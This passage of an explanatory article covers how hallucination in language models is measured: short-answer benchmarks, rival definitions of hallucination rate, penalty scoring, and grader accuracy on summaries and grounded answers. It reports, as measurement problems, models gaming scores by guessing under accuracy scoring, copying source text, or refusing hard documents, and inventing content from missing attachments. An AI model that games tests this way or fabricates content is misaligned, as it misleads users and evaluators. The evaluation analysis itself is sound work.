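### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions. The researchers, who work at Google, removed questions in stages:

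| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 |

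The original set had 119 near-duplicate questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model's knowledge of that one subject could move its score by 2.7 points. Near-duplicates also make the margin of error look smaller than it is, because 119 similar questions provide less information than 119 different ones. The original set was also unbalanced. Science and technology took up a large share of the questions, and almost a third of the answers were dates, so a model that was bad at dates would have looked bad at facts in general.

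The search for conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%), far more than OpenAI's estimate of 3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Haas and colleagues had already filtered repeatedly for questions that models got wrong. Models are marked wrong more often on faulty questions than on sound ones, so this filtering raised the share of faulty questions.

Haas and colleagues also changed the grader. To find its weak spots, they had it grade each reply ten times and read the replies whose grades varied most. One weak spot was numbers. For example, the old grader rejected a reply of 8,333 to a question about UN volunteers in 2019 whose reference answer is 8,282. They therefore wrote an acceptable range into each numeric reference answer, generally about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities, 5% for very large ones, and an exact match for small counts. On the same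 1,073 questions, this raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

Another change directly affects hallucination rates. In SimpleQA, a reply that lists several possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters without choosing one is graded as incorrect, so it counts as a hallucination. SimpleQA Verified changed the grading instructions so that the same reply is "not attempted" and counts as an abstention.

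On average, models scored about the same on the new set as on the old. Removing faulty questions made the test easier, but keeping the hardest ones offset this. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost between 3.5 and 4.4 points, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. Haas and colleagues had picked hard questions by finding ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. This selection may explain why GPT-4o and the newer Claude models scored lower, just as building a flagged set from one model's failures lowers that model's score.

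Both versions ask mostly about obscure facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set called FACTS Parametric that starts from questions that interest many users, although it too keeps only those that models find difficult. Wikipedia has to support every answer, so a model probably saw the fact in training. A wrong answer is then more likely to be a failure of recall than a gap in the training data.

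### One table, three hallucination rates

When a test grades each response as correct, wrong or unanswered, a hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by some total. Testers use at least three totals: all questions, the questions the model attempted, and the questions it did not answer correctly. SimpleQA results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show how much the choice matters. The model gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and left 5% unanswered. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the figures were 22%, 26% and 52%.

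| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40 / 100 = 40% | 26 / 100 = 26% |
| Attempted questions | 40 / 95 = 42% | 26 / 48 = 54% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 40 / 45 = 89% | 26 / 78 = 33% |

The smaller model looks better over all questions, worse over attempted questions, and much better over questions not answered correctly.

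OpenAI calls the 40% and 26% figures hallucination rates, but doesn't specify in the card whether they are shares of all questions or only of attempted ones. A reader could easily assume the latter, because the same passage describes SimpleQA as a measure of "accuracy for attempted answers". For the smaller model, the rate is a share of all questions, because the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions in OpenAI's later web post on hallucination add up to 100%. Independent results from Haas and colleagues are consistent with this. In their test, GPT-5 Mini attempted 40.4% of the questions and got 42.8% of those right, so it was wrong on 57% of attempted questions and 23% of all questions, and the second figure is close to OpenAI's 26%.

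Each rate answers a different question about the model:

- Over all questions, the rate is the chance that someone who asks such a question will get a false answer. A model can lower it by refusing more often.
- Over attempted questions, it is the chance that an answer is false, given that the model provided one. This matters most to a user who is already looking at an answer. Wei and colleagues publish the same information in reverse, as the share "correct given attempted".
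- Over questions not answered correctly, it is how often the model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses this definition.

Artificial Analysis's rate comes closest to measuring a tendency to bluff, but it is a poor measure of how many false answers users receive. A model that gets 98 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other 2 has a rate of 100%. The rate can also rise as a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong and abstains on 25, for a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to the 25 it abstained on, it will get 75 right and still get 25 wrong, and its rate will rise to 100%.

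A tester can avoid most of this confusion by publishing how many questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and left unanswered, since readers can then calculate whichever rate they need. Publishing the accuracy and any one of the three rates is also enough, provided that the tester says which rate it is and the model didn't get every question right.

### The F-score and its loophole

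Leaderboards usually need a single number. Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect and *n* unanswered,

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

They acknowledge a loophole that Adam Kalai pointed out to them: a model raises its expected F-score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The loophole is wider than that, because the formula implies that a guess helps whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. Suppose a model gets 400 questions right and 200 wrong and leaves 400 unanswered, for an F-score of 50%. If it guesses on 100 of the unanswered questions and gets 30 right, its F-score rises to 50.6%, although 70 of its 100 new answers are false.

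The F-score therefore puts cautious models at a disadvantage. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 94.6%. Their answers were almost equally reliable, at 54.1% and 53.8% correct, but GPT-5's F-score was 52.3 and Opus 4's was 28.3. GPT-5 gave many more right answers, which is an advantage, but it also gave wrong answers to about 44% of all the questions, compared with 16% for Opus 4.

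### The case for penalising wrong answers

Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, favours guessing even more strongly, because a wrong answer scores zero, the same as "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date and no chance if it abstains, so guessing gives it a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason hallucinations persist after training. Developers tune models to do well on tests, and most tests use this kind of scoring. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. They doubt that adding a few hallucination tests could offset the incentive to guess on all the others.

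Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and subtract *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, then answering is worth

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, at 75% it is 3, and at 90% it is 9. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but that is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

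Applied to the GPT-5 card's results, the penalties give these scores per 100 questions:

| Threshold | Penalty | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 55 | 22 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 15 | −4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −65 | −56 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −305 | −212 | 0 |

The larger model scores higher up to a threshold of about 70%, and the smaller one scores higher above that. At 75%, a program that always printed "I don't know" would beat both. These scores are slightly unfair to the models, because OpenAI doesn't say it told them about any penalty, and a model warned of a 9-point penalty might have abstained more often. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. A single model could then do best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess it, and which model does best depends on its value.

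The incentive argument is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in real models comes from test scoring. Kalai and colleagues offer a proof and a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment in which developers changed the scoring and hallucinations fell. Models built under the same leaderboard pressure also abstain at very different rates. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4.1 declined to answer 0.7% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5%. Abstention also rose sharply from OpenAI's o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini. Developers can evidently train models to abstain before the benchmarks change, though those models then rank lower.

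A threshold also works only if a model can roughly estimate how likely it is to be right. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, more confident answers were more often correct, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Asking the same question 100 times gave a better estimate. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the share of attempts that produced the most common answer roughly matched the chance that this answer was right. So a model may contain information about how likely it is to be right even when its stated confidence is wrong.

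The choice of threshold is another weak point. Wei and colleagues had already suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers and called its size "somewhat arbitrary". Kalai and colleagues reply that an arbitrary threshold is acceptable if the instructions state it, as some national exams do. That makes the test fair, but ordinary users don't write thresholds into their questions. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't, so testers should also run the questions without mentioning penalties.

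Kalai and colleagues concede that three grades are too crude. Someone who knows only that a birthday falls in autumn can say so, which is more useful than a made-up date or a refusal. A test that accepts only an exact date gives that answer no credit.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test built around a penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, where the researchers work, runs it as a public leaderboard. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tested them on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. The models are told that it is better to admit they don't know than to give a wrong answer, and they answer from memory, without search or other tools.

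The grader, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, uses SimpleQA's three grades and adds "partially correct" for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the reference is 24.8. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

This is the 1-point penalty, which corresponds to a 50% threshold. Scores run from −100 to 100, and partial answers and abstentions add nothing. Artificial Analysis separately reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partial and unattempted answers.

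When the test came out in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 had the joint-highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions and scored around −10. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a score of 44.

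In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These scores can't be compared with those from the original version.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 implies that it gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions. It failed to answer 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank Fable above Carbon, even though Carbon was far better at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly.

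The hallucination rate should be read alongside accuracy. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the September leaderboard, at 1%. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered only one in a hundred wrongly, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. On v1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on the main score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

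One objection is that the models are tested without search, while many people use chatbots that can look things up. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools answered almost every question on SimpleQA Verified correctly. Jackson and colleagues respond that a model needs some knowledge of a subject to search it well, for example to recognise what an acronym stands for. Their results are most relevant to software that calls a model without search, which OpenAI says is common among developers. A low score on a memory test is weak evidence that a chatbot with web search will often be wrong in use.

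How to grade hedged answers is also debatable. One example question in the grader's instructions asks who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. If a model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the answer counts as not attempted and gets no credit. A researcher would find those two names much more useful than a blank reply. But if the grader gave full credit for a shortlist, models could raise their scores by listing guesses, which Haas and colleagues wanted to prevent. Partial credit that shrinks as the list gets longer would be a reasonable compromise.

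The grader is sometimes strict in ways that inflate the hallucination rate. If the right software version is 1.5.0 and the model writes 1.5, the grader must mark the answer incorrect, even though its instructions describe such an answer as "correct but incomplete". The model then loses a point and the answer counts as a hallucination, just as a made-up version number would.

Jackson and colleagues accept that giving a score of zero to a model that refuses everything is a weakness. They suggest a future penalty of half a point for wrong answers, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to 33%. They also note that GPT-5's role in writing the questions might favour OpenAI's models. Leaked questions seem to be less of a concern. The company published 10% of the original questions and kept the rest private, and across 86 models on v1.1, scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2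 points on average.

### What short questions miss about long answers

A short question forces the model to give one particular fact or decline, whereas in a long answer the model chooses which facts to include. A model asked for a biography can leave out a birthday it doesn't know without the grader recording an abstention. A model that does badly on questions about obscure dates might therefore write accurate biographies by keeping to what it knows, and one that does well might still invent many details in its biographies.

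Short-answer graders also ignore most of a long reply. The SimpleQA Verified grader checks only the part that answers the question, so a model can name the right governor, invent the dates of his next job, and still get full marks. These tests also can't detect mistakes in how a reply connects facts, such as giving the wrong cause for a real event.

Wei and colleagues call it an open question whether models that are more accurate on short questions are also more accurate in long answers. The GPT-5 results suggest that models can improve much more on one than on the other. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking was wrong on 40% of questions and its predecessor o3 on 46%, but in OpenAI's tests of long answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

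## Checking an answer against a supplied text

In a closed-domain task, the grader can check every statement in a long reply without looking anything up. Summaries are the usual test case. Another is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents related to a question and the model answers from them. The check has four steps:

1. Fix the source. Save exactly the text that the model received. If the software cut a long report short, a grader that sees the full report may find support that the model never had.
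2. Split the answer into sentences or claims, and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. A grader can't check "it is free" without knowing what "it" is.
3. Decide whether the source supports each claim.
4. Add up the results as a claim-level or response-level rate.

Many testers skip the second step and have the grader judge the whole answer at once, which is cheaper and sometimes more accurate.

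### A grading prompt and a worked example

OpenAI used GPT-4 as a zero-shot classifier in 2023 but kept its instructions private. A usable prompt can be short:

> Below are a source and some numbered claims from a summary of it. For each claim, copy the part of the source that is relevant to it, or write "none". Then choose one label.
>
> SUPPORTED: the source states the claim, or the claim follows from the source by simple reasoning.
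>
> CONTRADICTED: the source shows that the claim is false.
>
> NOT IN SOURCE: neither of the above, even if the claim is true.
>
> Use only the source, not your own knowledge.

The copied passages let a person check the grader's work quickly. Here is an invented source:

> The harbour museum in Oslo reopened on 3 June. It had closed in January so that builders could repair the roof. The city had set aside 10 million kroner for the repairs, which cost 12 million. Entry is free until the end of August.

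Suppose a model's summary makes four claims: the museum reopened in June after roof repairs, it had closed in March, it is in Norway's capital, and the repairs went over budget. The second claim contradicts the source, which gives a different month. The third is true, but the source doesn't mention that Oslo is the capital of Norway. The source doesn't say the repairs went over budget either, but a reader can work that out from the two sums it gives.

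The next table shows the labels a grader should give under the prompt's criterion ("follows from the source") and under three other criteria a tester might reasonably choose.

| Claim | Follows from the source | Stated outright in the source | Follows from the source plus common knowledge | Not contradicted by the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened in June after roof repairs | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
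| Had closed in March | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Is in Norway's capital | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Repairs went over budget | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Claim-level hallucination rate | 50% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

The same summary has a hallucination rate of 25%, 50% or 75% depending on one line of the prompt. The last two criteria agree here, but they would disagree if the summary added that a storm had damaged the roof, because a grader looking only for contradictions would accept that invented detail. At the response level, the summary fails under every criterion because of the wrong month. If the month were correct, the summary would pass under the last two criteria and fail under the first two.

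Real graders don't always apply the criterion they are given, and the format of the prompt affects how many errors they catch. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tried seven prompts on about 400 answers that people had already labelled. With the best prompt for GPT-4o, the model missed 32% of the answers that contained something unsupported. With a template based on SimpleQA's, it missed 98%. Adding a double-check to the best prompt cut the misses to 18%, but GPT-4o then rejected 39% of the sound answers, up from 17%. (The paper calls a miss a "false positive", because it treats a supported answer as the positive result.)

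### Entailment models and trained checkers

Before large models could do this job from instructions, researchers used entailment models, which take two texts and estimate whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A method called SummaC applies such a model to pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary, and combines the scores. In the museum example, SummaC would pair the claim about the budget with each of the four source sentences, and the pair containing the sentence that gives the costs should score high for entailment.

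Comparing single sentences fails when the support for a claim is spread across several. The museum example supports "The museum was closed for more than four months", but only when the January closure in one sentence is combined with the June reopening in another. AlignScore, a later method, reduces this problem by comparing each claim with longer chunks of the source. Its developers also trained it on several related tasks instead of entailment alone.

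Trained checkers learn to grade from many examples of supported and unsupported claims. These are expensive to get from people, so MiniCheck uses artificial ones written by GPT-4. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, trained the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). The model reads a source and a summary and gives a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Raising that cut-off catches more hallucinations but also rejects more sound summaries.

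The main advantage of these checkers is their low cost. The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest MiniCheck model has 7 billion. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, running its whole benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model. Checking a reply sentence by sentence with GPT-4 could easily cost ten times as much as writing it. Vectara also argues that grading one language model with another risks an "echo chamber", since the two may share blind spots. This reasonable concern also applies to MiniCheck, because a language model wrote its training examples.

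### How accurate the graders are

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets in which experts labelled whether a document supports a claim. When its maintainers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 to the comparison, the 7-billion-parameter checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was the most accurate grader, ahead of much larger general models. The checker's developers had trained it on examples written by the largest Llama 3.1 model, and the maintainers credited its lead to how those examples were selected.

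Newer large models now outscore the small checkers on some of these datasets. The scores below, from January 2026, come from Wizwand's pages *Binary Fact-checking on MeetingBank*, *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum* and *Binary Fact-checking on REVEAL*. They are macro-F1 scores, which average the F-scores for supported and unsupported claims so that the rarer kind counts equally.

| Grader | MeetingBank | MediaSum | REVEAL |
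|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 80.2 | 93.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 85.4 | 88.0 |
| MiniCheck | 77.8 | 74.3 | 91.0 |
| AlignScore-large | 76.5 | 75.8 | 92.2 |

GPT-5 leads the small checkers by about 10 points on MeetingBank but by less than 3 on REVEAL, where both small checkers beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tester therefore can't assume that a grader chosen by its average score will suit the documents at hand.

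Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared older graders on whole summaries. Most of them worked at Vectara, so they were testing their own company's product along with rival products. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A grader that guesses at random gets 50% on this measure.

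| Grader | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

The graders differ least on AggreFact, whose summaries come from models older than ChatGPT. On RAGTruth, where people marked the hallucinated passages in newer models' output, AlignScore is barely better than guessing. A checker that did well on the crude errors of 2020 models may be of little use on a current model.

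Splitting the summaries into claims raised AlignScore's average over the four datasets from 58% to 65% but lowered Bespoke-MiniCheck's from 73.5% to 71%. Splitting lets a grader check one fact at a time, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, it will flag 18% of sound ten-claim summaries (1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18).

### FaithBench

Every grader in the table did worst on FaithBench, a dataset deliberately built from hard cases. Its creators ran several detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, on summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and chose 75 articles on which the detectors disagreed most. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, each summarised every article, and people labelled the 750 summaries.

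The annotators labelled hallucinated content "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or added something unsupported, "benign" if it was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge, and "questionable" if the case was unclear. The statement that the museum is in Norway's capital would be benign. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators had chosen. By this rule, 396 summaries were unwanted, 84 benign, 67 questionable and 203 free of hallucinations.

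The articles were unusually hard to judge, so these numbers don't mean that models hallucinate in half of their summaries. The selection is also unfair to the detectors used to make it, just as a flagged set is unfair to the model whose errors it contains. HHEM was one of those detectors, so its score of 52.6% probably understates how well it does on ordinary summaries.

FaithBench reported that even the best detectors were close to 50% accurate. Tamber and colleagues later got 68.8% from o3-mini with a better prompt, but they had made the task easier by leaving out the benign and questionable summaries. The choice of criterion matters most for those summaries, and the annotators often disagreed about them.

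Showing the grader some human labels produced a larger gain. With a method called FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues gave o3-mini the other nine summaries of the same article, with the annotators' marks, before it graded the tenth. Its balanced accuracy rose to 84%. It caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of the 203 sound ones. As the number of examples grew, the grader improved mostly by catching more hallucinations.

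FaithJudge needs human labels for several summaries of each article in the test, so it can't grade summaries of a new document until people have labeled some. It suits testers who plan to compare many models over time on a fixed set of documents. It missed almost a fifth of the unwanted summaries, but the researchers noticed annotation errors in the data, which may explain some of the misses.

### Vectara's leaderboard

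Vectara has published hallucination rates for language models since 2023. Each model summarises a set of articles, and HHEM scores each summary against its article. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's summaries that HHEM flags, excluding refusals. In the prompt, Vectara tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and to keep the summary within 20% of the article's length.

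By late 2025, the leading models had such similar hallucination rates that the leaderboard could barely separate them. Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles, half of which were shorter than about 220 words, with more than 7,700, including legal, medical and financial texts and technical manuals. The longest run to about 20,000 words (32,000 tokens). Vectara reports that rates on the new set are much higher. For example, Finix-S1-32B had a rate of 0.6% on the old articles in August 2025, according to a copy of the old table in Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, and 1.8% on the new ones.

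Vectara attributes the rise to harder articles, but it also changed the prompt and the grader. The old leaderboard used HHEM-2.1, and DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists HHEM-2.3 for the new one. To separate the effects, Vectara would have to grade some old summaries with the new HHEM. Without that, a change in a model's rate doesn't show that the model itself changed.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate of the models Vectara discussed, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Later models from the large developers did little better. CodingFleet (2026), a software vendor's blog, gives these figures from Vectara's table of May 2026:

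| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

Strong reasoning models may score badly here because they draw more conclusions from what they read. Vectara's prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer", so a summary stating that the museum's repairs went over budget would violate it even though the statement is correct. Vectara hasn't published how often HHEM flags valid inferences. If it flags many of them, part of the 12% for Opus 4.7 reflects a style of summary that many users would welcome.

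The 1.6-point difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 is larger than its margin of error from sampling, which is about 1 point with about 7,700 articles. But that margin doesn't include HHEM's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten models in FaithBench by the number of hallucinations that people had found, and compared this ranking with Vectara's old leaderboard. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order, while FaithJudge's ranking reversed only 6. The human ranking came from just 75 difficult articles, so it isn't definitive either, but small gaps on Vectara's leaderboard are weak grounds for choosing one model over another.

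### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding includes requests other than summarising. People wrote its 1,719 prompts, each of which contains a document, a question or task, and an instruction to use only the document. In one prompt, the document describes how courts have treated medical marijuana cases, and the question is what the First Circuit concluded. Medical documents make up 29% of the set and legal ones 22% (Google DeepMind, 2024). The documents average 2,500 tokens, so most are far shorter than the 32,000-token maximum.

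Several models grade each answer. A grader passes an answer as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The score is the average of the graders' separate pass rates, so an answer that only one of two graders passes counts as half accurate.

The graders also check whether the answer deals with the request. Without this check, a model could score well by writing almost nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which the document supports but which doesn't explain the fall. FACTS Grounding counts such an answer as inaccurate. Subtracting a score from 100 doesn't give a hallucination rate, because some failures are evasive answers that contain nothing false.

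In the first version, the graders were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The second version uses the same prompts but replaces the graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives these scores for December 2025, most of them with a margin of about 2 points:

| Model | Score |
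|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

The top score is lower than the 83.6% a much older model got, most likely because the new graders are stricter. Google compared old and new graders on 320 answers that people had labelled. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 68 of these answers were ungrounded, meaning they contained something the prompt didn't support. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught about 10 of the 68, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and GPT-5 caught 46. But Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 81% of all the answers and GPT-5 on 72%, because Gemini 1.5 Pro passed nearly everything and most answers were grounded. Google chose its graders by macro-F1, which doesn't reward a grader for passing nearly everything.

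The new graders are stricter, but they also reject sound answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17% of them and GPT-5 rejected 27%. At those rates, a model that never hallucinated would score about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may be close to the highest score possible. The graders' error rates also imply a score of about 42% for a model whose answers were all ungrounded, but o3 scored lower. Either o3 often failed the responsiveness check, or the graders treat some models' answers more harshly than others.

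Google uses more than one grader because models tend to favour their own output. The two graders in the second version rank second and third on the leaderboard, behind another Gemini model. Those rankings could reflect this bias, but belonging to the same family as a grader didn't help GPT-5.1 or o3. Tamber and colleagues found little sign of self-preference in their own test. As a grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 31 of its own responses and 29 of o3-mini's, while two other graders ranked it first.

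GPT-5 is near the top of the FACTS Grounding leaderboard but has a hallucination rate above 10% on Vectara's. Different tasks or different graders could explain this. Gemini 3 Pro isn't the most faithful to a source on either leaderboard, though it is newer and generally more capable than some of its rivals.

### Long sources and copied text

Vectara sorted its articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rise with length. Models may lose track of details in long texts. The 20% limit may also contribute, because it allows longer summaries of longer articles, and a longer summary can contain more claims that could be wrong.

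The grader may also do worse on long sources. Many small checkers can read only a short text, so a tester has to cut the source into pieces and check each claim against each piece. A claim that combines a figure on page 2 with another on page 40 will then look unsupported. To measure this, a tester can add claims known to be correct and claims known to be wrong to summaries of short and long documents, then compare the grader's error rates for the two lengths.

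Tamber and colleagues point out that a model could also technically avoid hallucinations by repeating some or all of the article. Vectara's length limit rules out copying the whole article, but a model could still copy the first few sentences, which might even pass as a decent summary because news articles usually put the main points first. Publishing the share of each summary that repeats the source word for word would reveal such copying. Even a grader that has the source can miss that a copied sentence is misleading, for instance when the model copies a claim but leaves out the next sentence, which withdraws it.

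### Refusals and wrong sources

Leaving refusals out of the hallucination rate makes a model look better if it refuses hard documents. Suppose a model hallucinates in 30% of its summaries of 200 hard articles and in 5% of its summaries of 800 easier ones. If it summarises all 1,000, its rate is 10%. If it refuses the hard ones, its rate falls to 5%, although it is no more accurate on any article.

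Vectara guards against this by publishing each model's answer rate, and its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. In the example above, a model could still refuse 50 of the hard articles and stay within that limit, which would lower its hallucination rate from 10% to about 9%. FACTS Grounding avoids the problem by counting an unresponsive answer as a failure, but a model that correctly says a document doesn't contain the answer then gets credit only if the graders recognise that as a proper response.

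Sources can also be wrong. Under FACTS Grounding, models must follow the document even where it contradicts their training data, so a model that corrects an error in the document fails. That rule is right for measuring faithfulness, but a company with a RAG product also needs to know how often its documents are out of date or irrelevant to the question. A product with a 2% hallucination rate can still give many unhelpful answers if it fetches the wrong document for 10% of questions.

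Wrong sources are also useful for testing the grader. If a tester changes Oslo to Bergen in the museum article and the summary says Bergen, the grader should pass the summary. A large model that recognises the real museum may rely on its own knowledge despite the instructions and reject the summary. Small checkers have an advantage here because they have less knowledge of their own to rely on.

### When the document or tool is missing

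Some prompts refer to a text that the model hasn't received, because the user forgot to attach "the attached report" or because a search tool failed and returned nothing. The response should state that the text is missing. If it summarises the report instead, everything specific in the summary is a hallucination.

To build such a test, a tester can delete the document from prompts that come with one and leave the wording unchanged. For tools, the tester makes each search return an error and counts the answers that describe search results anyway. Grading is easier than usual because the source is empty, so any specific claim about its contents fails. Well-known reports are harder to grade because the model can describe them accurately from memory. The answer counts as a hallucination if the model presents that description as a reading of the attachment, but not if it explains that no file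 arrived and offers what it remembers.

The test also needs the original prompts, with their documents in place. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always replying that nothing was attached.

A harder version asks for something that the supplied document doesn't contain. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) asks models 204 questions about a metric that is absent from a target document, which is surrounded by long stretches of other text. GPT-5.5 avoided making up evidence 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others. With 204 questions, the margin of error on Opus 4.8's score is about 5 points, so its gap to the leaders is real on this test, but the difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be chance.

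## Checking long answers claim by claim

Testers can check a short factual answer against the one right answer, and a summary against its source text. A long open-domain answer has no source text, and testers can't write a reference answer in advance because many different selections of facts would be correct, as in a biography. Instead, they split the answer into claims and look for evidence on each one.

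### One biography, step by step

Suppose a user asks about a botanist, invented for this example, and the model replies:

> Ilse Varnholt (1898–1971) was an Austrian botanist. She catalogued the mosses of Tyrol with her brother Karl, who later became mayor of Innsbruck. Her 1934 book about them is among the most beautiful ever written on plants.

The grader first extracts the claims. The opening sentence contains four: a birth year, a death year, a nationality and a profession. Extraction goes wrong when the grader skips a claim or adds one the model didn't make, for example that Karl was also a botanist.

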